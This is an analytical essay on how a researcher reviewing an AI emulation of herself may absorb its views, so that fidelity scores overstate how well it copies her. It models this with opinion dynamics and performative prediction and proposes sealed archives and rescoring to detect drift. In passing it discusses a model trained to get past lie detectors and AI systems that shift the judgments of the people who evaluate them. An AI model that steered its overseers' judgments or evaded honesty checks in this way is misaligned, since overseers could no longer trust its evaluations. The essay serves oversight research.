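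Marit's emulation would have better material than the twins did. It would learn from her papers and her comments on drafts, which cover the same subject as the questions it has to answer, while the twins had to predict a view on luxury goods from a personality test. It should do well on positions she has already defended, but the questions in the review are new, and on those it may fall back on the model's defaults more often.

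These studies measure the answers people give, and none tests whether an imitation reaches an answer by the same steps as the person it imitates. The nearest thing to evidence is the friend in the Personal Imitation Game who missed being contradicted. An emulation could share nearly all of Marit's conclusions without raising the objections she would raise along the way.

The studies together suggest that developers can copy a person's voice more easily than her judgment. If so, the first emulations will be fairly close to Marit in tone, but when her writings don't settle a question, their answers will be much closer to a generic AI's. Imitation seems safe when the emulation differs from the person only slightly, and about equally in every respect, which won't be true of these emulations.

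### Would she trust it more because it sounds like her?

Zhang and colleagues, who found that people accept more AI text when it is in their own style, also asked 176 people how much they felt the finished text was theirs. On a seven-point scale, this feeling was about a point lower when people wrote with AI suggestions than when they wrote alone. Adapting the suggestions to a sample of the person's writing raised it by 0.43 of a point. Raters found these texts no better than those written with ordinary suggestions, so better help doesn't explain why people accepted more.

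The adaptation was slight, since GPT-4o reduced each sample to five features, such as tone and formality, and followed only those. An emulation built from years of Marit's writing might have a larger effect. But only the people who got adapted suggestions had provided a sample, and doing that may in itself have made the tool feel more like their own.

The same thing seems to happen with advice. In *Talking to an AI Mirror*, Shirvani, Liu and colleagues (2025) built mental-health chatbots that presented themselves as the user's future self. They recorded how each person would comfort a friend, then had the chatbot comfort that person in the same way. Across 180 participants, people engaged more with these copies, emotionally and intellectually, than with a chatbot that played a generic counsellor. The copy's believability partly explained the difference. This result applies only partly to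 Marit, because people can engage with a chatbot without agreeing with it, and someone who wants comfort has little reason to look for mistakes.

People may also treat the same system differently from one page to the next. *Rewriting the Self* (2026), a study of AI that rewords people's troubling thoughts, found that users saw the AI as a mirror, as another self or as a separate social actor, depending on how much the text resembled them. Marit might read a page that sounds like her as a record of her own thinking, and start to argue only when the text stops sounding like her. That would misdirect her attention, because how much a page sounds like her is a poor guide to whether the argument is hers.

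*Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) raises the related possibility that users project their existing view of themselves onto the copy. If Marit expects the emulation to agree with her, she may read her own position into a vague paragraph and approve it. Her verdict would then be wrong even though she hadn't absorbed anything.

None of this research measured whether people's own views or writing changed afterwards. An experiment could repeat the one on biased autocomplete with two assistants that push the same opinion, one in a generic voice and one trained on the participant's own writing, and record participants' views some weeks before and some weeks after. If the familiar voice changed people's views more, Marit's emulation would be a greater risk to her independence than an ordinary chatbot with the same opinions. The familiar voice might also change them less, since people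 may be quick to object when someone attributes to them opinions they don't hold.

### Pushing back

Some people's writing seems to move away from AI style. Doshi and Li (2025), in *Writing in Symbiosis*, compared what 2,100 users of the chat platform Discord wrote before and after the release of ChatGPT. They counted a text as AI-like if a recent language model predicted it well and a model trained only on older text predicted it poorly. By this measure, the writing of 18% of the users became more like AI's ("adopters"), while that of 21% stayed distinct from it or became less like it ("resistors"). Another 41% ("pragmatists") changed their style only moderately but wrote more about AI, and the rest fitted no group.

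The labels "adopter" and "resistor" imply motives that can't be inferred from the data. An adopter may just have pasted in chatbot text, and a resistor may dislike AI prose or may never have read much of it. The measure is also open to doubt, because a recent model can more easily predict any text that mentions recent games and events. Doshi and Li balanced the broad topics between the two periods, but that may not remove the problem.

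Their figures over time are more suggestive. The average text became more AI-like until mid-2023, and then a good part of that rise reversed, much as speakers later dropped "delve". Marit would have less reason to avoid her emulation's style, since nobody will accuse her of sounding like a machine for sounding like herself.

Few people have yet spent time alongside a working imitation of themselves. The Personal Imitation Game (Wellyanto and colleagues) describes one who has, its lead author, but mainly reports the emotional burden of preparing the data. He had to go back through conversations with former partners and with friends who have since died. He also had to write down what was distinctive about his own style. That is an odd task when the aim is to copy his natural style, since it might make him self-conscious about his habits, though it might also help him keep them.

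In the 20 rounds against the system, he and his imitation typed in the same chat, so he was reading it while trying to write as himself. Comparing his messages from the first and last of those games would be a small, direct test of absorption. It would probably detect none, because the games took less than two hours in all, while Marit would be reading an imitation for a year.

She might well push back against the emulation during that year, but that wouldn't necessarily keep her independent. Suppose she really does like to open with a concrete case, and the emulation, which exaggerates all her habits, opens every page with one. After fifty pages the device seems trite to her and she stops using it. Her reaction against the emulation has moved her away from her own baseline.

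## What would absorption do to the fidelity score over successive rounds?

The engineers would not see Marit's movement directly, whatever its direction. In each round they compare the emulation's work with Marit's current work or verdicts, and the difference they find is the *measured gap*. A small gap means a high fidelity score. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate what absorption would do to that score.

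### Two parties on one scale

Put Marit and the emulation on a single scale, which might stand for how seriously each of them takes some risk. Marit is at *a* and the emulation is at *e*. In each round Marit moves a share α of the way toward the emulation. (The previous section called this share *a*.) At the same time, the engineers' corrections move the emulation a share β of the way toward Marit:

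new *a* = *a* + α(*e* − *a*)

new *e* = *e* + β(*a* − *e*)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

new gap = (1 − α − β) × old gap.

If α and β are small and their sum is above zero, the gap shrinks toward zero. Marit moves by α times the initial gap in the first round, α(1 − α − β) times the initial gap in the second, and so on. In total, she ends up α/(α + β) of the initial gap away from her baseline.

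Let Marit start at 0, her baseline, and the emulation at 10. After ten rounds they stand as follows:

| Absorption (α) | Correction (β) | Measured gap | Marit's distance from baseline | Emulation's distance from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 5.99 | 4.01 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.23 | 3.31 |
| −0.05 | 0 | 16.3 | 6.3, away from the emulation | 10 |

In the first case the engineers never retrain the emulation, yet the gap falls by 40%, which looks like progress. In the second case they do retrain it, and it improves. They have removed two thirds of the original error, but someone judging by the gap of 1.07 would think they had removed nearly nine tenths. If the rounds continue, Marit and the emulation meet at 2.5, and the score is perfect.

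In the third case, Marit reacts against the emulation and moves away from it, so it looks worse than it is. Engineers who saw that gap might throw out an emulation that was no further from her baseline than it was on the first day.

### Which of them moved?

The gap depends only on the sum of α and β, so very different histories can produce the same scores in every round. In the second case that sum is 0.20. If α were 0 and β were 0.20, Marit would still be at her baseline and the emulation would be 1.07 units away from it. If α were 0.20 and β were 0, the emulation would still be at 10 and Marit would have moved 8.93 units toward it. More rounds of the same measurement would not help the engineers distinguish these two histories.

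Choosing between emulations by their scores could make the problem worse. Suppose two versions both start with a gap of 10 and get no corrections, but one writes more persuasively, with an α of 0.10 instead of 0.05. If Marit reviewed only that version for ten rounds, the gap would shrink to 3.49. If she reviewed only the other, it would shrink to 5.99. The engineers would keep the persuasive version, even though nobody designed it to persuade and it started out no more like her than the other.

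Other alignment methods have the same problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that by treating human preferences as fixed, current methods may reward an AI for influencing people. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, likewise object to treating preferences as a target that exists independently of the system. If a system helps shape what people want, giving them what they want is weak evidence that it served them well.

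### A pull back to baseline

Marit has published papers, colleagues who know her views and reasons she worked out years ago, all of which might pull her back. Suppose that in each round she also moves 0.10 of the way back to her baseline. With α at 0.05 and the emulation fixed at 10, she stops drifting at 3.33, where the two pulls balance:

0.05 × (10 − 3.33) = 0.10 × 3.33.

Friedkin and Johnsen built the standard model of this kind in *Social influence and opinions* (1990). People in the model keep adjusting to one another's opinions, but whatever shaped their first opinions continues to affect them, so a group can settle without agreeing. Friedkin and Johnsen derive that when one of two people never changes opinion, the other's total change is a constant proportion of their initial disagreement. In Marit's case the proportion is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.10), or a third. Experiments on people's opinions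 support the model fairly well, according to *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025), though the people in those experiments were influencing one another.

The pull helps more when the engineers also retrain the emulation. With β at 0.15, Marit and the emulation can now settle only at her baseline, because if they met anywhere else, she would keep moving back and the emulation would follow her. They approach it slowly, and the emulation is still 2.93 units from her baseline after ten rounds and 0.70 after thirty.

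All of this depends on Marit being pulled toward where she started. *Intransigence or compromise* (Wang, Sennhed and colleagues, 2026) studies a chain of discussions in which people enter each one attached to the opinion they held at the end of the last. In its example, five people give each other equal weight and are slightly stubborn. One starts at 1 and the others at 0, and over many discussions they all converge on 0.2. Their attachment slows the convergence but doesn't preserve their original opinions.

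Suppose Marit does a round every week, and each January she starts to believe she has always held her current views. She drifts to 3.33 in the first year. In the second year she is pulled back only to 3.33, so she drifts a third of the remaining distance to the emulation, reaching 5.56, and in the third year she reaches 7.04. Eventually she reaches the emulation. This worry is realistic because people in the writing-assistant experiments seemed to misremember their earlier opinions as closer to the assistant's.

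*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) also allows for people anchored to something other than their first opinion, such as a position they got from the media. Marit might use her colleagues as an outside anchor, relying on them to notice when she stops sounding like herself. But if they consult the emulation every day, their idea of her may change too.

### Predictions that change what they predict

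A traffic service that predicts a quiet road can fill it with drivers. A video site that predicts someone will like a video puts it at the top of her screen, which makes her more likely to watch it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out a general theory of such cases, in which using a model changes the data it is supposed to predict. Marit's emulation predicts what she would write. Once she reads the prediction, it becomes partly self-fulfilling if α is positive and partly self-defeating if α is negative.

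A model can then reach a low error by fitting people as they are, which the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls *learning*, or by changing them to fit the model, which it calls *steering*. In the second row of the table, learning accounts for three quarters of the fall in the gap and steering for one quarter.

The theory also distinguishes two ways a model can be good. Let *D*(*θ*) be the data people produce once model *θ* is in use, and let Risk(*θ*, *D*) be the model's average error on *D*.

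- A model *θ** is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ**)). Retraining it on the data it brought about would leave it unchanged.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)), where each candidate faces the data that it would bring about itself.

Suppose Marit's baseline is 0, and emulation A is also at 0 and doesn't move her. Her answers to different questions scatter around 0 with a variance of 4, so A's mean squared error is 4. A is stable because retraining wouldn't move it. Emulation B is at 6 and answers every question from one template. After Marit has read its answers for months, hers cluster around 5 with a variance of 1. B's error is (6 − 5)² + 1 = 2, half of A's. B isn't stable, because retraining would move it to 5, but its lower error means A can't be optimal. B gets that lower error by making Marit's answers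 more uniform and moving them five units from her baseline.

So "optimal" is misleading here. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) makes the general point that choosing a rule for its accuracy ignores whether it produces good outcomes.

Stability is no guarantee either, because the data people produce at a stable point never count against the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to echo chambers for this reason. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable point if people respond weakly enough to the model. On Marit's scale, with squared error, "weakly enough" means that the place where she settles must move by less than one unit for each unit the emulation moves.

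With the pull back to baseline, the point where she settles shifts by a third of a unit for each unit the emulation moves. If the engineers wait for her to settle each round and then retrain the emulation to match her exactly, the emulation goes from 10 to 3.33, then to 1.11 and 0.37, and ends at her baseline. Without the pull, the condition fails and every point on the scale is stable, because she eventually settles wherever the emulation is, and her answers would then confirm any emulation.

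The basic theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which describes Marit poorly because she would still remember last year's emulation while reviewing this year's. The model in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) is closer to Marit's situation in this respect. It has one reader, whose opinion lies between −1 and 1, and one news service, which learns from her clicks whether to show her articles for or against some policy. The reader's next opinion is a weighted average of her original prejudice, her current opinion and the latest article. A reader with opinion *o* clicks on an article in favour with probability (1 + *o*)/2.

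If a reader starts at 0.2, gives her prejudice and the news equal weight, and is shown only articles in favour by the service, her opinion settles at 0.6 and her chance of clicking rises from 60% to 80%. The service has no new information about her. Rossi and colleagues conclude that the service's success can't be separated from its effect on her opinion. They also found that showing articles more randomly reduces this effect but leads to fewer clicks.

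Unlike the news service, an emulation's engineers want to match Marit and gain nothing from making her more extreme. But their score would have the same defect.

### Agreement that is not a second opinion

So far the model covers what Marit thinks, but not how sure she is. When the emulation agrees with her on a new question, she may take that as support for her view, even though the emulation may agree only because it learned the view from her.

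Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model this mistake. A group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. The people make their own noisy measurements, and they also update on the AI's estimate as if it were independent evidence. The AI in turn updates on theirs. Everyone therefore counts some of the same evidence again and again. Let λ₁ be how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI, where 1 means as much as their own measurements. With *N* − 1 people and one AI, the group's estimates settle on a false value if

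(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

and below that threshold they converge on the truth.

With 100 people, a trust of just over 0.1 on each side is enough. Marit is alone with her emulation, so the product of the two trusts has to exceed 1 by itself. Developers build an emulation to defer to its original. If it gives her view five times the weight of its other evidence, she only has to give its view a little over a fifth of the weight of her other evidence. She might well do that, particularly if she thinks of it as a faster version of herself.

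The result reflects double counting more than anything about Marit. It depends on nobody ever noticing where the agreement comes from, and Qiu and colleagues point out that fact-checking and other outside sources of knowledge counteract the effect. A researcher who knows that her emulation learned from her has reason to discount its agreement. She would find it harder to discount an argument if she had absorbed it from the emulation in one round and the retrained emulation repeated it to her in the next.

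### When Marit can't pick out her own page

Engineers might prefer a test that looks more objective than a rating. They could show Marit two unlabelled pages, one hers and one the emulation's, and ask her to pick out her own. If she did no better than chance, the result wouldn't show whether the emulation had become like her or she had become like the emulation.

We can quantify this with the two-party model. Suppose each party's pages are normally distributed around its position, with a standard deviation of 5. Marit then picks correctly with probability Φ(gap/(5√2)), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. At the initial gap of 10, she is right 92% of the time. When the gap has fallen to 1.07, she is right 56% of the time, or about 28 times in fifty trials, a score she could easily get by guessing.

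Suppose a skilled reader compares one of the emulation's current pages with one that Marit wrote before any exposure. If the engineers' corrections closed most of the gap between Marit and the emulation (α = 0.05, β = 0.15), the reader tells the pages apart 68% of the time. If the gap closed only because Marit changed (α = 0.20, β = 0), the reader tells them apart 92% of the time, as on the first day. Marit's own result is 56% in both cases.

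A result near chance may also mean that the judge can't detect real differences. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) reports that in the Dennett experiment, people with no background in philosophy did little better than guessing, while experts judging the same answers did much better.

Replacing Marit with an AI judge wouldn't necessarily help. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked language models whether texts came from a person or an AI. Simple word counts separated the two kinds of text quite well, and so did the models' internal representations. The models mostly didn't use this information in their answers, and several tended to give the wrong answer.

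A high success rate is ambiguous too. Marit may recognise her page because she remembers writing it, or because she has reacted against the emulation and now writes less like it than she used to.

### Retraining on what she writes now

The engineers will want to retrain the emulation on Marit's latest writing, since it is the best evidence of her current views. The model represents this retraining with β, which moves the emulation toward those views. Anything she has absorbed then enters the emulation's training data as her own work.

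*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes the same loop across society, in which future language models will learn from people whose behaviour current models have shaped. It distinguishes this from *model collapse*, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose information about the human original. A filter that removed all AI-written text might prevent model collapse, but it would not remove Marit's unaided pages, because she wrote every word of them.

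Her rewrites also weaken the correction, because they keep part of what the emulation wrote. If she removes only half of the difference, a correction based on that page moves the emulation half as far, so β is effectively 0.075 instead of 0.15. With α at 0.05, she ends up 40% of the initial gap away from her baseline instead of 25%.

Engineers usually guard against an inflated score by testing a model on text they kept out of its training. This works here only if Marit wrote the text before she was exposed to the emulation. If they hold back a tenth of this year's pages, those pages contain as much absorbed material as the rest.

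### People change anyway

Old text has its own disadvantage because Marit would have changed over the years even without an emulation, and this *natural change* is easy to confuse with absorption.

Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026), in *When Writing Style Drifts*, give an idea of how large this drift can be. They trained software to judge whether two German texts had the same author, using writing from 2004 to 2025 on a fan-fiction site. On pairs of reviews written within a year of each other, the software's F1 score was 0.90, where guessing would give about 0.5. On pairs written nine to ten years apart it was 0.69, and much of the loss came after the first year. Some of the drop may be due to changes of subject, since people move on to other stories. The researchers found no sign that AI had made authors harder to recognise since 2022.

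People also seem to change in ways that language models don't. Cao, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*, followed 412 writers of research abstracts, blogs and news articles over at least five years each. Three language models each wrote a counterpart to every text, on the same topic and of the same length. The researchers averaged each writer's texts by year and added up the distances between consecutive years' averages. In meaning, 75% to 85% of the writers changed more than their AI counterparts, depending on the model. In emotional tone and related features, 76% to 97% did, but in word choice only 20% to 33% did.

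Part of the measured movement is probably noise. The 500 abstracts came from 100 authors over five years, so each author's yearly "average" was a single abstract, and any two papers by one person differ even if she hasn't changed. The models were also older and had not been trained on the authors' work. Still, an emulation plausibly stays the same between retrainings while the person it emulates changes.

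Natural change can widen or narrow the gap. Suppose α and β are both zero and Marit moves 0.2 units per round for reasons of her own. After ten rounds, the gap grows from 10 to 12 if she moves away from the emulation and shrinks to 8 if she moves toward it. The smaller gap looks the same as one caused by absorption.

It also means that even a perfect copy could influence her. Suppose the emulation matches Marit exactly on the first day and her natural change is again 0.2 units per round. With no exposure, she would be 10 units from her starting point after fifty rounds. If she reviews a copy that the engineers never update, with α at 0.05, she gets only 3.69 units away because it keeps pulling her back. If the engineers do update it, with β at 0.15, she gets 7.75 units away, and the measured gap never exceeds 1.

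In that case, absorption slows the researcher's development. Comparing her with her baseline would not reveal this, because she would look reassuringly unchanged. An archive of her answers, sealed before exposure to the emulation, would show how much she had changed, but not how much she would have changed without it.

### The weakest assumptions

The model's least realistic feature is its single scale, because Marit's wording, opinions and standards could all move at different speeds. Her total shift on each depends on the ratio of α to β, so she drifts furthest where the engineers' corrections are slowest. Suppose they fix the emulation's wording quickly (β = 0.30) and its judgment slowly (β = 0.02), with α at 0.05 for both and initial gaps of 10. After ten rounds, Marit has moved 1.4 units in wording and 3.7 in judgment. This is roughly what to expect if voice is easier to copy than judgment,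 and it is worse for the developers than the reverse would be.

The rates are unlikely to be constant either. Marit might absorb only the differences she doesn't notice. If α were zero until the gap fell below 5, and 0.05 after that, she would end up 1.1 units from her baseline instead of 2.5. She might also become warier with practice, or more trusting as the emulation improved.

No study has measured α for a researcher who reviews an emulation of herself. The closest experiments, on faces and moving dots, found shifts of very different sizes, and neither gives a rate per round for someone who weighs arguments. With β at 0.15, Marit would end up 6% of the way from her baseline to the emulation if α were 0.01, and halfway there if α were 0.15.

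## When has the original learned something, and when has the check been spoiled?

In the model, any shift in Marit's views toward the emulation's counts as drift, even when she changes her mind because the emulation was right. But a researcher who read good arguments all year and never changed her views would be a poor researcher and a poor choice to copy a thousand times.

When Marit changes her mind, the developers therefore need to know both whether the change made her a better researcher and whether she can still tell them what she would have concluded alone. A good argument can make her a better researcher and also make it harder for her to tell them that.

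### A good objection and a bad score

One example is the company that trains a model to pass a lie detector. On her unaided page, Marit recommends testing the model afterwards with a second detector that wasn't used in the training. She writes that if the model passes that too, it has probably become honest. One of the emulation's pages includes the objection that the company built both detectors from the same collection of lies, so they probably miss the same ones, and a model that has learned to get past the first may well get past the second.

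Marit looks up how the company built the detectors, finds that the objection is right and drops her recommendation. She has learned something and will catch the same flaw in the next proposal that has it.

Then she marks the page as something she would put her name to, and she is right to. She also marks it as something she would have written, because by now the point seems obvious and typical of her. But she had answered the same question a few weeks earlier without thinking of this point. The engineers record that the emulation reproduced her thinking when it had improved on it.

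In this round they could catch the mistake by comparing the two pages. In the next round Marit raises the objection herself on a page she writes unaided about another test. The emulation raises it too, so the match makes the emulation look faithful to her.

The false credit does little harm with this objection, because anyone can check that the objection is sound. False credit would matter more on a question where nobody could check the emulation's work.

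Marit's mistake about what she would have written is an example of *hindsight bias*, in which people who have learned something overestimate how much of it they would have known anyway. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, Fischhoff (2003) asked students to read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and to estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened, which is close to what the engineers ask of Marit. The students still overestimated what they would have known.

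FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat this work and one success. The success, with 890 people, repeated the second experiment, which is more relevant here. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) found that people who already knew an outcome lowered their estimates when asked to judge without hindsight. So Marit could probably set aside some of what she has learned, but she couldn't know how much.

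People can also improve and lose track of their earlier views at the same time. In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (2023), Groß and colleagues taught people facts about some of the objects in a category. People then remembered their old estimates for the other objects as more accurate than they had been, and made better estimates for new objects.

### Which Marit should the emulation match?

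*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight standards for an AI that serves someone whose preferences it can influence, and finds a serious flaw in each. Three of them correspond to ways Marit's engineers could score the emulation: against her judgment before exposure, her judgment now, or the judgment she would have by now if she had worked alone.

Let *v*(*θ*) be 1 if Marit, in state of mind *θ*, would have written the page with the objection, and 0 if she wouldn't. Before exposure, *v* was 0. Now it is 1. For the Marit who worked alone, the engineers can only take an average over the states she might have reached:

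Σ *P*(*θ* | no emulation) × *v*(*θ*).

If she had a 30% chance of finding the objection on her own in the meantime, the page scores 0.3. The same page can therefore count as a complete failure of imitation, a complete success, or anything in between.

The strongest reason to use Marit's judgment from before she was exposed to the emulation is that the developers chose to copy her as she was then. They picked her for the work she had already done, and the promise was that the copy would do no worse than she would have done without it. The emulation also couldn't have influenced her by that point, and she left a written record.

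But that record goes out of date. It contains nothing about models that came out later, which is a severe handicap in alignment research. An AI that serves only a person's initial preferences may also lock them in. The 2024 paper gives the example of a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns even though he would have come to question them. Marit before exposure might not even want this kind of authority. If she hoped the emulation would find her mistakes, an emulation that followed her wishes would change her.

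The earlier Marit also may not have had one settled answer to every question. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the cases in every session for up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to the same case 6% to 20% of the time, and more often on the harder cases. They were members of the public, not doctors, so a researcher judging arguments in her own field may well be more consistent. Still, a single old verdict on a hard question is a rough guide to what she thought.

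The case for using her current judgment is that she knows more. She has read the new papers, checked the objection and changed her mind for a reason she can defend. It would be odd to say her view stopped being hers when she corrected it. She is also the one who has to answer for the work if it turns out to be wrong.

But an AI can score well by this standard by changing the judge's opinions. In an example from the 2024 paper, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first one scores −100 by his own judgment, but it turns him into a believer, so each later one scores +100. The system's total is positive from the third one on. If Bob's final opinion decides the value of everything that came before, the system does well even with one. Marit's emulation doesn't plan to change her opinions, but a score based on her current verdicts has the same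 weakness.

The judgment Marit would have developed if she had worked alone avoids both problems, at least in principle. It allows her judgment to mature with age but excludes whatever the emulation contributed. This is probably what most people would mean if they asked whether the emulation still thinks like Marit.

Nobody can observe that Marit, however, and it isn't obvious what "alone" should mean. It could mean working without this emulation but with an ordinary chatbot, or with colleagues who had been reading the emulation's pages. This standard also gives the emulation no credit for teaching her anything. Kanwal and Tran use a similar comparison to propose limits on how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences from the path they would otherwise have taken. They are most worried about changes that leave people worse off, but a limit on distance alone would penalize the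 emulation for the valid objection just as it would for a mistake.

All three versions of Marit would sign the page after reading it. They disagree only about whether she would have written it, so the engineers don't have to treat one version as the authority on every question. The living Marit is the best judge of whether the objection is sound, because she has examined it and knows the most. But she is a poor judge of whether she would have raised it herself, so for that question the engineers need what she wrote before she was exposed to the emulation, or an estimate of what she would have concluded without it.

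### What makes a change legitimate?

Philosophers who write about changes in people's values often ask whether a change was *legitimate*, meaning it came about in an acceptable way. A workshop abstract, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, argues that AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes or hinder legitimate ones. Most of this work concerns what people want or care about. Marit's case is partly easier, because an argument about lie detectors can be right or wrong regardless of what she wants.

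One possible test is whether she can give reasons for the change. Keswani and colleagues found that they couldn't learn enough from people's choices alone. Some of their participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were getting tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. Anyone training an AI on the answers would need to respond to these two explanations in opposite ways, so Keswani and colleagues want future studies to collect people's reasons too.

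Marit passes the test easily. Her reason is that both detectors come from the same collection of lies, and a colleague who has never read the emulation can confirm that. She would do worse if she had started cutting her discussion of some risk from a paragraph to a sentence and could say only that one sentence felt like enough. The test is therefore quite good at separating learning from habit, as long as somebody else checks the reasons, because a mistake absorbed from the emulation may also come with reasons.

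But good reasons don't make her account reliable, because she would give the same ones if she had thought of the objection herself. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, had students read a text about whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children. On the study's nine-point belief scale, a higher number meant a weaker hold on the student's original view. In the first experiment, students whose text contradicted them moved from 2.23 to 4.02 on average but remembered starting at 3.58, so they were aware of only about a quarter of the change.

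Some of that error was probably ordinary forgetting, since at least seven weeks had passed and students whose text agreed with them also misremembered a little (2.06 became 2.48). A second experiment showed the same pattern. In it, students listed all the evidence they could recall from the text, and those who listed more were no better at remembering what they used to believe.

*Awareness of the source* helps more with this problem. If somebody tells Marit after the review which page came from the emulation, she can change her mark to "right, but not mine", which removes the false credit. Knowing the source doesn't affect whether the objection is sound, and she still won't know whether she would have thought of it by the following month. Awareness also helps only with ideas she can point to. If her sense of how much evidence a claim needs has shifted over fifty pages, no single page is the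 source.

A third approach asks whether the person endorses the change. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a test of this kind for nudges, which steer people toward an option by changing how it is presented. A nudge is acceptable if people judge afterwards, with full information and clear heads, that it left them better off. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses why this test fails when the nudge changes the person who judges it. Pettigrew imagines that he would rather stay childless, but the government nudges him into adopting a child. He comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, so it passes the test even though it went against what he wanted at the time.

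Marit's approval of her own change is weak evidence for the same reason. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, add that people might be happy with a life-changing decision whichever way they make it. If Marit had spent the year with an emulation that leaned the other way, she might now be just as happy with its views.

Pettigrew's own test asks people both before and after, and has them weigh the values of their earlier and later selves each time. In his example, he values a childless life at 12 and life as a parent at 8 beforehand, but would value life as a parent at 128 once he was one. If he gives his present self three quarters of the weight, parenthood comes to

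(3/4 × 8) + (1/4 × 128) = 38,

which beats 12, so the nudge turns out to be legitimate after all. That may be a reasonable way to choose on behalf of several selves. It is no use for scoring an emulation, because the engineers are asking a factual question about what Marit would have concluded, and averaging her answers before and after exposure doesn't answer it.

They could instead ask only whether the *earlier* Marit would endorse the change. In the lie detector case she surely would, since she accepted the objection as soon as she had checked it. This is good evidence that she learned something, but not that she would have thought of the objection herself.

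The 2024 paper proposes a stricter rule that an AI's behaviour is acceptable only if every version of the person that could result would like it at least as well as the AI doing nothing. The objection passes this rule too, because every version of Marit would rather know about a flaw in her test. A shift in how much space a risk deserves probably fails, because different versions of her would disagree about it. In many of the paper's examples, only doing nothing satisfies the rule. For Marit, that would mean never reading the emulation's pages.

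A large change is also easy to endorse one small step at a time. Suppose Marit would give some risk a full page in January, and each month she gives it a tenth less space than the month before, always for reasons she would have accepted a month earlier. After twelve cuts, the risk gets a little over a quarter of a page. In January, Marit might have called that negligent, even though she would have agreed to the first cut.

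## How could a drifting original be detected, and how could drift be limited?

The engineers can keep what Marit wrote in January as a record of how she saw things then, which they can't get by asking her in December. A *sealed archive* is a set of answers and texts that the original produces before exposure and the engineers store unseen. They keep it out of the emulation's training data, and Marit doesn't reread it. Months later they open part of it and check how well the emulation matches those answers. If Marit approves more of the emulation's pages each round but the emulation doesn't match the archive any better, she has probably changed.

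The keepers of the kilogram had a similar problem. Until 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of one metal cylinder near Paris. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) kept that cylinder and its six official copies in a safe and used other cylinders for everyday work. When it compared them in 2014, for the first time in more than twenty years, the official copies had changed by an average of only 1 microgram relative to the original. The everyday cylinders had lost enough mass to put the Bureau's working kilogram out by 35 micrograms. Stock (2021), in *Overview of mass calibration work and maintenance of BIPM working standards*, attributes the loss to wear. The Bureau now weighs less often and limits how often it uses each cylinder. It uses six of them 4 to 10 times a year, three once a year, and three, according to the BIPM, only once every five years. The rarely used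 cylinders serve as a check on those used more often.

Marit's sealed answers would serve the same purpose as the cylinders in the safe, but the engineers can use each one only once. After they have adjusted the emulation to match an answer, they can no longer use that answer to test it. If Marit rereads the answer, it may also influence what she writes next. She shouldn't compare the answers herself, because the engineers are testing her judgment. Two colleagues could instead read each sealed answer beside the emulation's, without labels, and record whether the conclusions and main reasons agree.

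### Marking old pages again

The archive records what Marit used to conclude, but not how strictly she used to mark. Exam boards have to watch for the same kind of change in their markers. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes a common method, which is to mix answers that experts have already scored with the new ones. A marker who disagrees with the experts too often may need retraining. No expert knows better than Marit what she would have written, so the engineers would have to use the marks she gave before exposure. They would mix some of the pages she marked then with the new ones, without telling her.

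Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, study *trend scoring*, in which examiners rescore a selection of papers from an earlier exam. They show that the method of selecting papers can make scoring appear to drift when it has not.

Suppose that before exposure Marit passed 80 pages out of 100 and failed 20. She isn't perfectly consistent, so if she had marked them all again a week later, 8 passes would have become fails and 8 fails would have become passes, leaving her pass rate at 80%. A year later the engineers pick 20 of the old passes and all 20 old fails for her to mark again. Even if her standard hasn't moved, they should expect 2 of these passes to become fails (8 in 80) and 8 of the fails to become passes (8 in 20). Her pass rate on the selected pages would then rise from 50% to 65%, and she would seem to have grown lenient.

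Donoghue and Sgammato solve this by looking at each original score separately and comparing the later scores with second scores given at the time. Marit should therefore mark some pages twice before exposure. If she reversed 40% of her fails then, reversing 40% a year later would not be a sign of drift, but reversing 70% would. The smallest sample in their simulations was 50 papers, so the engineers won't learn much from a handful of old pages per round.

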